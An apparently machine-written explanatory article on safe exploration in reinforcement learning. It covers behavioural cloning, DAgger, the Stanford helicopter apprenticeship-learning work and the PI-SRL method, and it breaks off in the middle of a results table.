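# Using demonstrations and prior knowledge to keep reinforcement learning agents from unsafe actions

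## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and what prior knowledge can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Engineers have used it to train game players, robots, vehicle controllers and language models. Outside a simulator, some actions cause real harm the first time an agent tries them. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing such harm. One long-standing group of methods gives the agent knowledge that it would otherwise have to gain from harmful mistakes. This knowledge can come from recordings of a person doing the task, a controller that engineers already trust, a supervisor who can step in, or experience from earlier tasks.

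The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state (for a car, perhaps its position, its speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead) and chooses an action, such as a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Its return, as García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the expected value of the discounted sum

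r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return.

Average return is a poor guide to safety because it can hide a rare disaster. A delivery robot that finishes its routes two minutes early but crashes once in ten thousand trips may well have the best return available, depending on the penalty its designers set for a crash. A constrained Markov decision process removes the crash from the reward and tracks it as a separate cost. The agent then maximises its return while keeping the expected total cost below a budget. With a cost of 1 per crash and a budget of 0.01 per trip, the designers tolerate one crash in a hundred trips. García and Fernández point out that a good threshold is hard to choose.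 They also object that such constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, which seems the more serious problem. To stay within a budget, an agent has to know the costs of its actions, and without outside help it learns them by taking those actions and incurring the costs.

### What random exploration costs

Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The most common method, epsilon-greedy, is crude. The agent picks a random action on a small fraction of steps and takes the action that currently looks best on the rest.

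Suppose that in every state one action in ten is fatal, that the agent acts at random on 10% of steps, and (generously) that its best guess is never fatal. The chance of a fatal action is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per step. Over 100 steps the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and over 500 steps it passes 99%. Reducing exploration to one step in a thousand cuts the 100-step risk to about 1%, but the agent then gathers new experience a hundred times more slowly. Each random action is still as likely to be fatal, so the same amount of exploration carries the same risk.

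More sophisticated exploration is not obviously safer than random exploration. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that some algorithms assume every untried action is probably good, and so make no attempt to avoid the dangerous ones. Other algorithms follow a consistent exploratory plan over many steps. These could do more damage than random actions, which are less likely to carry a bad plan through.

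Adjusting the exploration rate does not change the fact that an agent without prior knowledge can label a state as dangerous only after visiting it. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments, an agent needs some knowledge from outside its own experience to avoid undesirable situations completely. Even methods designed around risk have this problem. They describe an algorithm by Geibel and Wysotzki that estimates the probability of ending in an error state and steers away from it, but the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to form the estimate. Those visits are harmless in a video game, but a helicopter that crashes cannot get itself back in the air.

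Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes such cases by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) deals with environments where the agent's destruction always remains possible. The paper presents its finding as a fundamental negative result for safe exploration, and argues that researchers need to specify what they are trying to achieve because the usual standards for a good learner are unsuitable in these environments.

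Still, people avoid most fatal mistakes without making them first. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little prior knowledge to choose the book. Engineers often supply such knowledge by hand, for instance by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the possible disasters are few and the designers know all of them, but the designers of an agent that runs a power grid probably do not.

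### Ways to supply the knowledge

García and Fernández distinguish three ways to use outside knowledge in exploration: giving the agent initial knowledge, deriving a policy from a finite set of demonstrations, and having a teacher advise the agent while it learns.

Many agents keep an estimate, for each state and action, of the return that will follow. A designer can set the starting estimates from a teacher's recorded runs or from an earlier task, so that early exploration concentrates on the states that matter. According to the survey, Song and colleagues drastically reduced collisions with obstacles in simulated grid mazes just by choosing better starting values. But the agent keeps exploring after this initial phase, and sooner or later it reaches states that the starting knowledge did not cover, where it has no information about how to act.

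A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a person or controller (the demonstrator) doing the task. An agent can use a set of demonstrations to work out a policy offline, where a bad intermediate guess can't hurt anyone. It can copy the actions directly or, as with the Stanford helicopter, use the recordings to learn a model of how the machine responds and then compute a policy for that model. The computed policy may be better than the demonstrator's. With either method, the recordings limit the result, and they don't show what the agent should do in a state that no demonstration contains.

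Advice during learning is meant to fill that gap. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert. If the agent decides when to ask for advice, it needs a way to tell that it needs help. Clouse's 1997 method, one of the earliest, has the agent ask when its value estimates for the best and worst available actions are nearly equal, on the theory that the agent then doesn't know what to do. In a maze, however, the true values are nearly equal almost everywhere, because a wrong turn adds only a few steps, so nearly equal estimates are weak evidence that the agent needs help. If the teacher decides when to step in, it has to watch the whole time, and García and Fernández found no rule in the methods they surveyed for when the teacher should act.

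In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues suggest that demonstrations could supply a baseline policy, so that even if the agent must learn more, "exploration away from the baseline policy can be limited in magnitude". They also propose using a model of the environment to limit the agent to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, a dive toward the ground is acceptable as long as the trusted policy could still pull out of it. A safe but suboptimal policy used this way is called a fallback policy. They also suggest asking a person to approve each risky action, but doubt that this scales, because an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to judge.

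The proposal is a sketch with no supporting experiment. "Limited in magnitude" could refer to how far any single action departs from the baseline, how often the agent departs at all, or how much its action probabilities shift overall, and limiting one would not necessarily prevent the same accidents as limiting another. The proposal also assumes that a policy learned from demonstrations is itself safe to follow.

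### Copying a demonstrator, and drifting away

The simplest way to obtain such a policy is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Each recorded state is an input, and the action the demonstrator took in it is the correct output. The learner never acts during training, so it cannot harm anything.

The analogy with image recognition fails once the clone takes control, because the clone's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not change the next photograph. A cloned driver that steers slightly wrong may see a view of the kerb that a competent demonstrator never had. With no examples of that view, it is likely to err again, and by more. This process, in which small mistakes carry a cloned policy into states that the demonstrations never showed and lead to further mistakes, is called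 compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much worse the clone can do than the demonstrator. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε in a state drawn from the demonstrator's own runs, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε, and for some tasks the excess does grow with the square of the task's length.

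With an error rate of 0.001 per step and a task of 100 steps, an agent would make an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes did not affect later states. The bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10. It grows with the square of the task length because a mistake can affect every step that follows. About 9.5% of runs contain a mistake. If the first one is unrecoverable and every step from then on costs 1, an early mistake ruins nearly the whole run, and the average cost over all runs is about 4.9, roughly fifty times the cost if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the expected number of mistakes to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the most a run can cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

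More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering. Adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to imitate it would get stuck against an obstacle, because its training data had no examples of getting loose.

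Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which begins with ordinary cloning. The learner then runs its own policy, the algorithm records the states the learner reaches, and the demonstrator gives the action it would have taken in each of them. The learner retrains on all the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the policy almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after fifteen.

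The guarantee also improves. Suppose a single wrong action can add at most u to the future cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Then, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an excess cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error on the states that the learners themselves visited, which are harder, so it may be larger than the clone's ε. With u = 1 and the earlier numbers, the term that grows with T falls from 10 to 0.1.

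DAgger has two limitations for safety. First, it lets an imperfect learner act. The kart learned about the edge of the track by driving over it, after which the game put it back in the middle. Ross and colleagues allow the demonstrator to take some of the actions in early rounds, which should reduce such accidents but not rule them out. Second, the bound depends on u, which is small when the demonstrator can quickly undo the damage. For a fatal action, u is about as large as the number of steps remaining, and with u = 100 the bound is back at 10, so the improvement is smallest for the most serious mistakes.

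### What recent theory has changed

For more than a decade many researchers took the quadratic bound as the reason why offline copying is inferior to asking the demonstrator online. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap is smaller than that. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the policy according to how little probability it gave to the action the demonstrator actually took. It is already the standard loss for training language models. Suppose the learner picks from a finite set Π of candidate policies, total reward over a run lies between 0 and R, and there are n demonstrations. For a deterministic demonstrator, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone falls short of the demonstrator's reward by at most

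8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The task length, H, does not appear in this result, whereas the older analysis had an extra factor of H. If each step can earn up to 1, so that R = H, the shortfall now grows in proportion to H instead of H².

The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. If a clone and a deterministic demonstrator start in the same state and face the same random events, they visit the same states until they first choose different actions. The probability that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same on the demonstrator's runs as on the clone's, and a run with a disagreement loses at most R. Training with the log loss keeps that probability low regardless of how long the runs are. If there are enough demonstrations to hold it to 1%, a 100-step task loses at most 1 on average and a 200-step task at most 2. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. Errors spread evenly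 at 0.001 per step would still affect 9.5% of 100-step runs, but the new analysis limits the share of runs that can go wrong after a given number of demonstrations.

This result requires that the set of candidates contain the demonstrator's actual policy. It also requires that the same parameters govern every step, as they do in nearly all practical systems, so that the set does not grow with the length of the task. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow significantly with task length. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complicated demonstrator. In these experiments the demonstrator was a neural network and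 the clone had the same architecture, so the clone could represent the demonstrator's policy. No one can guarantee this for a human pilot, whose actions are also not deterministic.

Their lower bound also implies that, under the same conditions, no method of querying the demonstrator online, including DAgger, does better than cloning for every set of policies. Online methods can do better for particular sets. In one example, which they admit is contrived, a state that the demonstrator never enters would reveal which policy the demonstrator is following. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the right policy in a handful of runs, while both cloning and DAgger stay slow, but a cautious designer would like to forbid visits to states the demonstrator avoids.

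Robots raise a separate problem because their actions are continuous. A clone can choose exactly the demonstrator's chess move, but it will never reproduce a steering angle to the last decimal, so the chance of "any disagreement" is always 100% and the argument by whole runs gives no useful bound. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow far faster than quadratically with the task's length. This can happen even when the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast and the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. For some such tasks, every smooth deterministic clone makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor exponential in the task's length.

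The construction uses two possible systems with different dynamics. Each has its own demonstrator, whose policy keeps that system stable but destabilises the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Applying no control would keep both systems stable, but it would imitate the demonstrator poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of a similar system, a policy trained by plain behavioural cloning strayed badly. Random noise, or no input at all, gave larger errors at first but ended up doing better than every learned policy.

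This is a worst case, and the walking figure, which also has continuous actions, showed nothing like it, so the result probably doesn't predict how any particular robot will behave. It does explain why robotics laboratories use action chunking (predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between) and diffusion policies (which generate actions by a learned random process). Both reduced the drift in the simulation. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the states around the demonstrator's path and the demonstrator's own policy corrects disturbances. If the system is unstable by itself, they show that in the worst case no method relying only on ordinary recordings avoids exponential growth.

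### Staying close and getting better

Collecting spread-out demonstrations can itself be dangerous, because somebody has to visit those states, and near a cliff the useful ones are close to the edge. Even a clone that copies perfectly performs only as well as the demonstrator. The guarantees for cloning and for DAgger bound how far the agent falls short of the demonstrator's performance, but they don't ensure that it will exceed it. To do better, an agent generally has to try something that the recordings do not contain, or trust a model of what would happen if it did. At that point the agent again doesn't know whether the action is safe, because the demonstrator may have avoided it knowing it was dangerous, or may never have thought of it.

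A designer can choose how much of this uncertainty to accept by setting how far the agent may depart from the demonstrations, or how soon it hands control back to a fallback policy. An agent that stays closer to the demonstrations meets fewer new dangers but has less room to improve.

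## The Stanford helicopter: a pilot's demonstration in place of deliberate exploration

A program can use a pilot's recorded flight to learn a model of the helicopter instead of copying the pilot's actions. The recording provides thousands of observations of how the helicopter responds to its controls. Abbeel and Ng (2005) prove in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, such a program never needs to take an action merely to find out what happens. They had practical reasons to want this result because they were developing a computer pilot for a radio-controlled helicopter at Stanford University.

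### The method they rejected

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, had given the strongest guarantees then available for an agent in an unknown environment. Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), counts a state as known once the agent has tried the actions there often enough to predict their results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* describes the steps. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes the best policy it can using the states it knows. If that policy is good enough, the agent stops learning and uses it. If not, it follows a policy meant to reach unknown states. The number of actions this takes grows polynomially with the number of states, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it.

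A helicopter's unknown states include most of the ways it can crash. Abbeel and Ng object that E3 would aggressively explore these states along with all the others, and that the same strategy could cause an explosion in a chemical plant. E3's guarantee doesn't rule out such outcomes. When future rewards are discounted, Kearns and Singh guarantee only that the agent ends with a near-optimal policy for whatever state it is then in. This holds even if the helicopter is wrecked, because all policies are then equally good. Kearns and Singh point out that when rewards are averaged over a long run, a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes", by which they mean low rewards early on, but this does not apply to mistakes that destroy the machine.

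Later work in this line has the same difficulty. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) handles very large or infinite state spaces by keeping a set of models that all fit the data so far and exploring where their predictions differ. Such differences are a good sign that there is something to learn, but predictions about a helicopter would probably differ most for manoeuvres that no pilot has dared to fly.

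People can also explore too aggressively. The first crash in the Stanford project happened in manual flight, while a pilot was exploring the helicopter's limits. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head, which holds the blades, disintegrated in mid-air from the strain.

### Flying the best policy and learning from its failures

Abbeel and Ng assume that the designers know everything about the task except the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The designers also choose a tolerance, α, for how far the final policy may fall short of the demonstrator's total reward. The algorithm then has five steps:

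1. The demonstrator does the task a number of times. The program records the states and actions and averages the total reward.
2. The program fits a model of the dynamics to all the recordings so far.
3. It computes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that model.
4. It runs this policy on the real machine several times and records what happens.
5. If the average reward is no more than α/2 below the demonstrator's, the program keeps the policy and stops. Otherwise it adds the new recordings to its data and returns to step 2.

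Fitting the model can be as simple as counting. If an action led from one state to another in 30 of 40 recorded attempts, the model gives that transition a probability of 0.75. For continuous quantities such as speed and tilt, the program fits an equation instead.

The program flies only exploitation policies, which are chosen to earn as much reward as possible according to the current model. If a policy fails, the recorded flight provides data on what the model got wrong. Engineers already repair simulators this way by hand, adjusting them until they correctly predict a controller's failure, and the paper is partly an attempt to explain when this works. Unlike DAgger, the program needs only a record of what the helicopter did next, so the demonstrator doesn't have to supply the right action for each state it reaches.

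A demonstration can also save a lot of searching. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on the paper, gives the example of tasks in which only one sequence of actions reaches the goal. With four choices at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. A learner guessing at random would need about that many attempts on average, whereas a single demonstration shows the correct sequence. The commentary also raises a doubt about step 3, in which the program computes an approximate policy from an approximate model, because the error in the policy adds to the error in the model.

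### When to trust a model's forecast

Abbeel and Ng bound the part of the error that comes from the model with a result called the Simulation Lemma. Let M be the real system and M̂ the model, which differs from M only in its dynamics. For a policy π, U_M(π) is the expected total reward of a run on the real system, and U_M̂(π) is the expected total in the model. Then

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εRmax + ηHRmax.

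H is the number of steps in a run, and Rmax is the largest possible reward for one step. For some set of state-action pairs, the model's probability for any outcome of the next step is within ε of the true probability. The chance that the policy leaves this set at some point during a real run is at most η.

Suppose a run has 100 steps and each step earns at most 1, so the total is at most about 100. With ε = 0.00001 and η = 0.001, the first term is 100² × 0.00001 = 0.1 and the second is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The model's forecast for the policy is therefore wrong by at most 0.2.

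The square in the first term arises in much the same way as the one in the bound for behavioural cloning. At each step, the real system and the model diverge with probability at most ε, which adds up to at most Hε over the run. Once they diverge, the run's total reward can differ from the forecast by up to HRmax. The model must therefore be very accurate for the bound to be useful. With ε = 0.001 the first term is already 10, and with ε = 0.01 it is 100, which makes the bound useless.

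The model only has to be accurate in the states the policy is likely to visit. It may predict inverted flight very poorly and still give a reliable forecast for a policy that almost never turns the helicopter over. The main proof depends on the inference that if a forecast is badly wrong, the policy must have visited states where the model was inaccurate.

### Why the failures must stop

Theorem 3 of the paper concerns both the quality of the final policy and the time it takes to find it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy π for which

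U_M(π) ≥ U_M(π_T) − α,

where π_T is the demonstrator's policy. It does so after a number of rounds that is polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, H, Rmax and the numbers of states and actions. This requires enough demonstrations and enough test runs per round, though polynomial numbers of these are sufficient too. In a version for continuous systems, the number of rounds depends on the dimensions of the state and the controls instead of on a count of states.

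The inequality follows almost directly from the stopping rule, because the program stops only after measuring a good enough result. Proving that the program eventually stops is harder. Suppose the demonstrator's true average is 90 and α = 8. With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate in the states the demonstrator often visits, so by the Simulation Lemma its forecast for the demonstrator's policy is within α/8 = 1 of the true average, and therefore at least 89. The program could have chosen the demonstrator's policy in step 3, so the policy it did choose has a forecast of at least 88, allowing another 1 for an imperfect search.

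Suppose this policy fails its test by scoring more than 4 below the demonstrator's measured average. Allowing for a sampling error of 0.5 in each average, its true value is below 87. The model has overestimated it by at least 1, so the policy must be reaching state-action pairs for which the model is inaccurate. With H = 100 and Rmax = 1, it must reach such a pair in at least one run in 200. Each visit provides data about the pair. After a limited number of visits, the model is accurate for every pair and can no longer overestimate any policy by that much, so the failures must stop.

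The argument also requires that new data not make the model less accurate in states where it was already accurate. If the program keeps separate counts for each state, data from one state cannot affect the counts for another. The continuous version is harder. The next state is a linear function of the controls and certain features of the present state, plus random noise, and the same coefficients apply everywhere, so an unusual test flight could distort the model of ordinary flight. Abbeel and Ng prove that enough demonstrations will, with high probability, keep the model accurate for the demonstrator's policy even if an adversary chooses all the later data.

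The demonstrator does not have to be good at the task, because the proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones can achieve this, as Abbeel and Ng remark, and so can bad demonstrations alone if they visit good parts of the state space. A novice who overshoots every turn and then corrects still provides data on how the helicopter behaves near the right path, while a clone trained on the same recordings would learn to overshoot. With a novice demonstrator, the stopping rule would need a higher target, since otherwise the program could stop as soon as it matched the novice.

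### What a single failure can cost

The theorem limits the number of failed attempts but not the harm done in any one of them. The proof relies on failed policies reaching states where the model is wrong, and a helicopter in such a state may crash. The analysis also assumes that every run starts afresh, so a crash loses only the remaining reward from that run.

Searching for the best policy in a learned model can make such failures more likely. The search picks the policy with the highest predicted performance, so it tends to favour policies that the model overrates. The algorithm does not discount predictions for manoeuvres on which it has no data. It also does not treat a manoeuvre as dangerous because the pilot never flew it, though later methods infer from such gaps what is forbidden.

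The limit on the number of attempts is also far too loose to plan with. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and runs of 100 steps, with α = 8 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee under the paper's explicit formulas requires more than 10¹⁵ demonstrations and allows more than 10¹⁵ rounds. The theorem is useful for its explanation of why failures eventually stop.

Like other tests on average reward, the stopping rule can accept a policy that occasionally crashes. If the demonstrator averages 90, a policy that crashes at take-off in 4% of flights and matches the demonstrator in the rest averages 86.4, which passes when α = 8.

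Abbeel and Ng base their claim about safety on experience. They write that, in practice, exploitation policies "tend to be more benign". Of the many dozens they had flown on the helicopter, none had deliberately jerked it back and forth as the pilot did before the first crash. This is plausible, since a policy designed to fly well would rarely need to swing the controls between their limits. However, this is evidence about only one cause of crashes, and such a policy can also crash if its model is wrong.

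### Flips, rolls and funnels

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used the algorithm on a competition-class model helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They ruled out E3 because its exploration policies are not designed to fly well and so would "invariably lead to crashes". Their own procedure never needed more than three rounds.

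The program learned flips and rolls without the pilot demonstrating them. The helicopter's sensors were less accurate upside down, so the pilot flew upright for five minutes while performing frequency sweeps, moving each control back and forth at varying rates to reveal how the helicopter responds. The resulting model was accurate enough for inverted flight on the first round. It could extrapolate this far because the researchers had built in the physical fact that, once gravity is subtracted, the forces on a helicopter, measured relative to its body, do not depend on which way up it is.

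Frequency sweeps are a form of exploration. The algorithm has no exploration step, but a person had already moved the controls in deliberate, informative ways before the algorithm started. The advantage over E3 is that a pilot can usually judge how far it is safe to push the machine, although this judgement can fail, as it did when the rotor head broke.

The researchers also flew funnels, in which the helicopter circles sideways while tilted steeply, with its nose or tail towards the centre. The pilot demonstrated the funnel itself, and the program needed two rounds. Over twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel, the root-mean-square position error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) was 1.5 metres. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert human pilots can maintain this accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

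Two other problems involved the reward rather than unfamiliar states, and they show that an exploitation policy can be unsafe if its reward is poorly chosen. The first flip controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator but oscillated on the real helicopter, so the researchers increased the penalty for abrupt control changes. They had also planned to weight the reward's 24 terms using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, in this case a pilot's flight. The intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly, and the researchers adjusted the weights by hand instead.

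### Learning a whole airshow

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, combined this work with much harder flights. Their pilot was Garett Oku. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* reports that he could fly aerobatics even with helicopters he had never seen. The researchers built a crude model from twenty minutes of general flight data and used it for every manoeuvre. Oku then demonstrated each new manoeuvre or airshow about ten times, and the researchers typically kept the best five recordings.

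The researchers first used the pilot's recorded demonstrations, none of them perfect, to infer the path he had meant to fly. Their algorithm treats each recording as a noisy, unevenly timed copy of that path. It lines the recordings up in time and finds a path that fits them all and is consistent with the helicopter's dynamics. A plain average would not work, because the pilot flew the same manoeuvre at slightly different speeds each time and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The researchers could also add advice of the kind a flying instructor might give, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

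The researchers then used the aligned recordings to correct the model. In some manoeuvres the crude model's vertical acceleration was wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity, largely because it left out the effect of the air that the helicopter sets in motion. The researchers needed accuracy only near the intended path, so they fitted separate corrections for each moment along it. The reward penalized the controller for departing from that path. This is more restrictive than the 2005 algorithm, which may fly whichever policy looks best in its model. The helicopter's controller could improve on the pilot mainly by flying his intended manoeuvre more accurately.

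In flight, the computer recalculated its controls twenty times a second, planning two seconds ahead from the helicopter's actual position. Unlike a cloned policy, this controller could use its model to find a way back to the demonstrated path. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, the helicopter recovered after a gust pushed it so far off the path during one manoeuvre that it had to turn 90 degrees to return.

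That manoeuvre was a tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and rocks back and forth like a metronome, as Stanford University puts it. The researchers' extensive attempts to write out a path for it by hand had failed repeatedly, but the path learned from demonstrations worked on the first flight. The helicopter also flew loops, stall turns, continuous flips and rolls, and two airshows that each combined more than ten manoeuvres in rapid sequence.

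On the helicopter's first autonomous attempt at one airshow, its root-mean-square position error was 3.29 metres. Adding flight data to the model, as in step 5 of the original algorithm, reduced the error to 1.75 metres. Oku, the pilot, agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. His mistakes differed from one recording to the next, so the path inferred from the recordings could leave most of them out.

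Oku demonstrated only ordinary flips for a manoeuvre called chaos, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning at more than 300 degrees per second. The researchers supplied most of the extra knowledge by redesigning the controller to steer the plane of the rotor regardless of where the nose pointed, and then adding a constant spin.

Auto-rotation is the emergency procedure for landing without engine power, using the energy stored in the spinning rotor. Collecting data for it was dangerous, because large control movements slow the rotor and can make the helicopter impossible to control. The pilot therefore made the large movements in powered flight and only gentle ones during auto-rotation, and the researchers designed the model to learn from both.

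They also slowed down the pilot's best landing for the computer instead of copying it exactly. Oku could judge height better than the computer, so he preferred to come in fast and time his final movements precisely. The computer could measure rotor speed better than he could and did not need as much forward speed in reserve, so a slower landing was safer for it. All 25 autonomous landings were gentle and caused no damage. This is a good record for such a difficult manoeuvre, but a system with a true failure rate of 11% would still succeed 25 times in a row about one time in twenty.

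Abbeel and colleagues' guarantees assume that some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right, which they acknowledge is highly unlikely for a helicopter. They also offer no theoretical analysis of how robust the full controller is. Based on a large number of successful flights and extensive simulation, they judge it nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the manoeuvres. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, so he could take back control by letting go. The flight results do not show how much of the safety record was due to him.

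## A simulated helicopter and a parking car: small departures from a safe controller

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm flies whichever policy looks best in its model, even if that policy leads into states on which it has no data. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) presents a more cautious learner, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), which keeps a record of familiar states and gives up control whenever it leaves them. It needs a controller that already does the task safely but not very well. PI-SRL first copies this controller, then makes small random changes to the copied actions and keeps the ones that seem to help. The original controller remains available throughout as a fallback.

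García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter and running a company. The hovering task came from a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. Twelve numbers describe the helicopter's state, including its position, speed and orientation, and each action sets four controls. An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes. The simulator registers a crash if the helicopter is more than 20 metres from its target, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, turns more than 30 degrees from its target orientation or spins faster than two turns per second. The helicopter loses points for being away from its target, so scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

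### Copying the controller into a memory

PI-SRL's policy is a list of stored cases. Each case holds a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that will follow. To choose an action, the program finds the stored state closest to the present one and repeats its action. It measures closeness by Euclidean distance:

d(s, sᵢ) = √((s₁ − sᵢ₁)² + (s₂ − sᵢ₂)² + … + (sₙ − sᵢₙ)²),

where s is the present state, sᵢ is a stored state and n is the number of measurements that describe a state. If the closest stored state is within a threshold θ, the present state is known, and otherwise it is unknown. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the controller does the task. A known state is therefore no farther from a stored case than the system typically moves in one step. For hovering, θ was 0.3.

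The first step starts with an empty memory. In an unknown state, the controller acts, and the program stores the state and the action as a new case. In a known state, the program repeats the stored action and adds nothing. If the memory exceeds a set size, the program deletes the cases it has used least. The controller chose all the actions at first, but after 40 to 50 parking trials it hardly acted. The car hit nothing during this stage, and in the pole task the pole never fell.

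García and Fernández also tried the simpler method of recording everything the controller did. They collected 600,000 cases from 100 hovering episodes, but the resulting policy kept crashing the helicopter. The selective method used at most 49,735 cases, and its policy hovered without crashing. That policy averaged −85,130 per episode, about 9% worse than the controller's −78,036.

García and Fernández blame compounding error for the failure of the larger memory. In the selective method, the clone does much of the flying while the memory fills, so the examples include states that the clone's own mistakes led to, as in DAgger. This is probably why the smaller memory works better. Unlike DAgger, PI-SRL always lets the controller fly in those states.

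The results from the other tasks fit this explanation. Recording everything worked about as well as the selective method in the parking and company-management tasks, where episodes last only a few dozen steps. In the pole task, which lasts 10,000 steps, the policy that used every recording usually failed.

### Adding noise to the copied actions

In step two, the program tries to improve on the controller. It runs the clone for a number of episodes and averages the returns that followed each stored state to estimate the value of each case. It then explores by drawing its action in each known state from a normal distribution centred on the stored action, with standard deviation σ. For a single control, about 95% of the actions fall within 2σ of the stored one. In an unknown state, the controller acts until the system returns to a known state.

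The program changes its memory only at the end of an episode. It ignores the episode if the total reward is more than 5% worse than the best so far. If the best hovering score were −13,940, for example, it would learn only from episodes that scored above −14,637. This should exclude most episodes with a crash, since crashes carry a large penalty.

If the episode is good enough, the program adds the states in which the controller took over, along with the controller's actions. For each noisy action it took in a known state, it calculates

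δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for that step, V(s) is the estimated value of the state, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose V(s) = 50, the reward is 2, V(s′) = 51 and γ = 0.99. Then δ = 2 + 50.49 − 50 = 2.49, so the action turned out better than expected. The program stores the noisy action in place of the old one and raises the value estimate by a fraction of δ. If δ is zero or negative, it leaves the case alone.

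Many small changes can add up to a very different policy. The parking controller always drove the long way round an obstacle. In one run, PI-SRL found a tighter path on the same side by trial 50 and a shorter one round the other side by trial 100. By trial 200, it had dropped the cases for the original route.

The update rule is optimistic. If a gust pushes the helicopter towards its target, a poor action can look good, and a later bad result from the same action does not reverse the update. García and Fernández acknowledge that such updates can be seen as risk-seeking. The 5% rule limits the problem, but an action can be dangerous without causing a crash in the episode that introduced it.

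### How much reward the extra noise earns

García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. For hovering, they ran each setting ten times for 5,000 episodes and averaged the totals. They also tested an evolutionary algorithm by Martín and de Lope, which had won the competition's hovering event. It starts from neural networks that imitate safe controllers and makes small changes to them. The per-episode averages in the table are the totals divided by 5,000.

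| Policy or method | Total over 5,000 episodes | Average per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, before step two | – | −85,130 | None |
| Controller | – | −78,036 | None |
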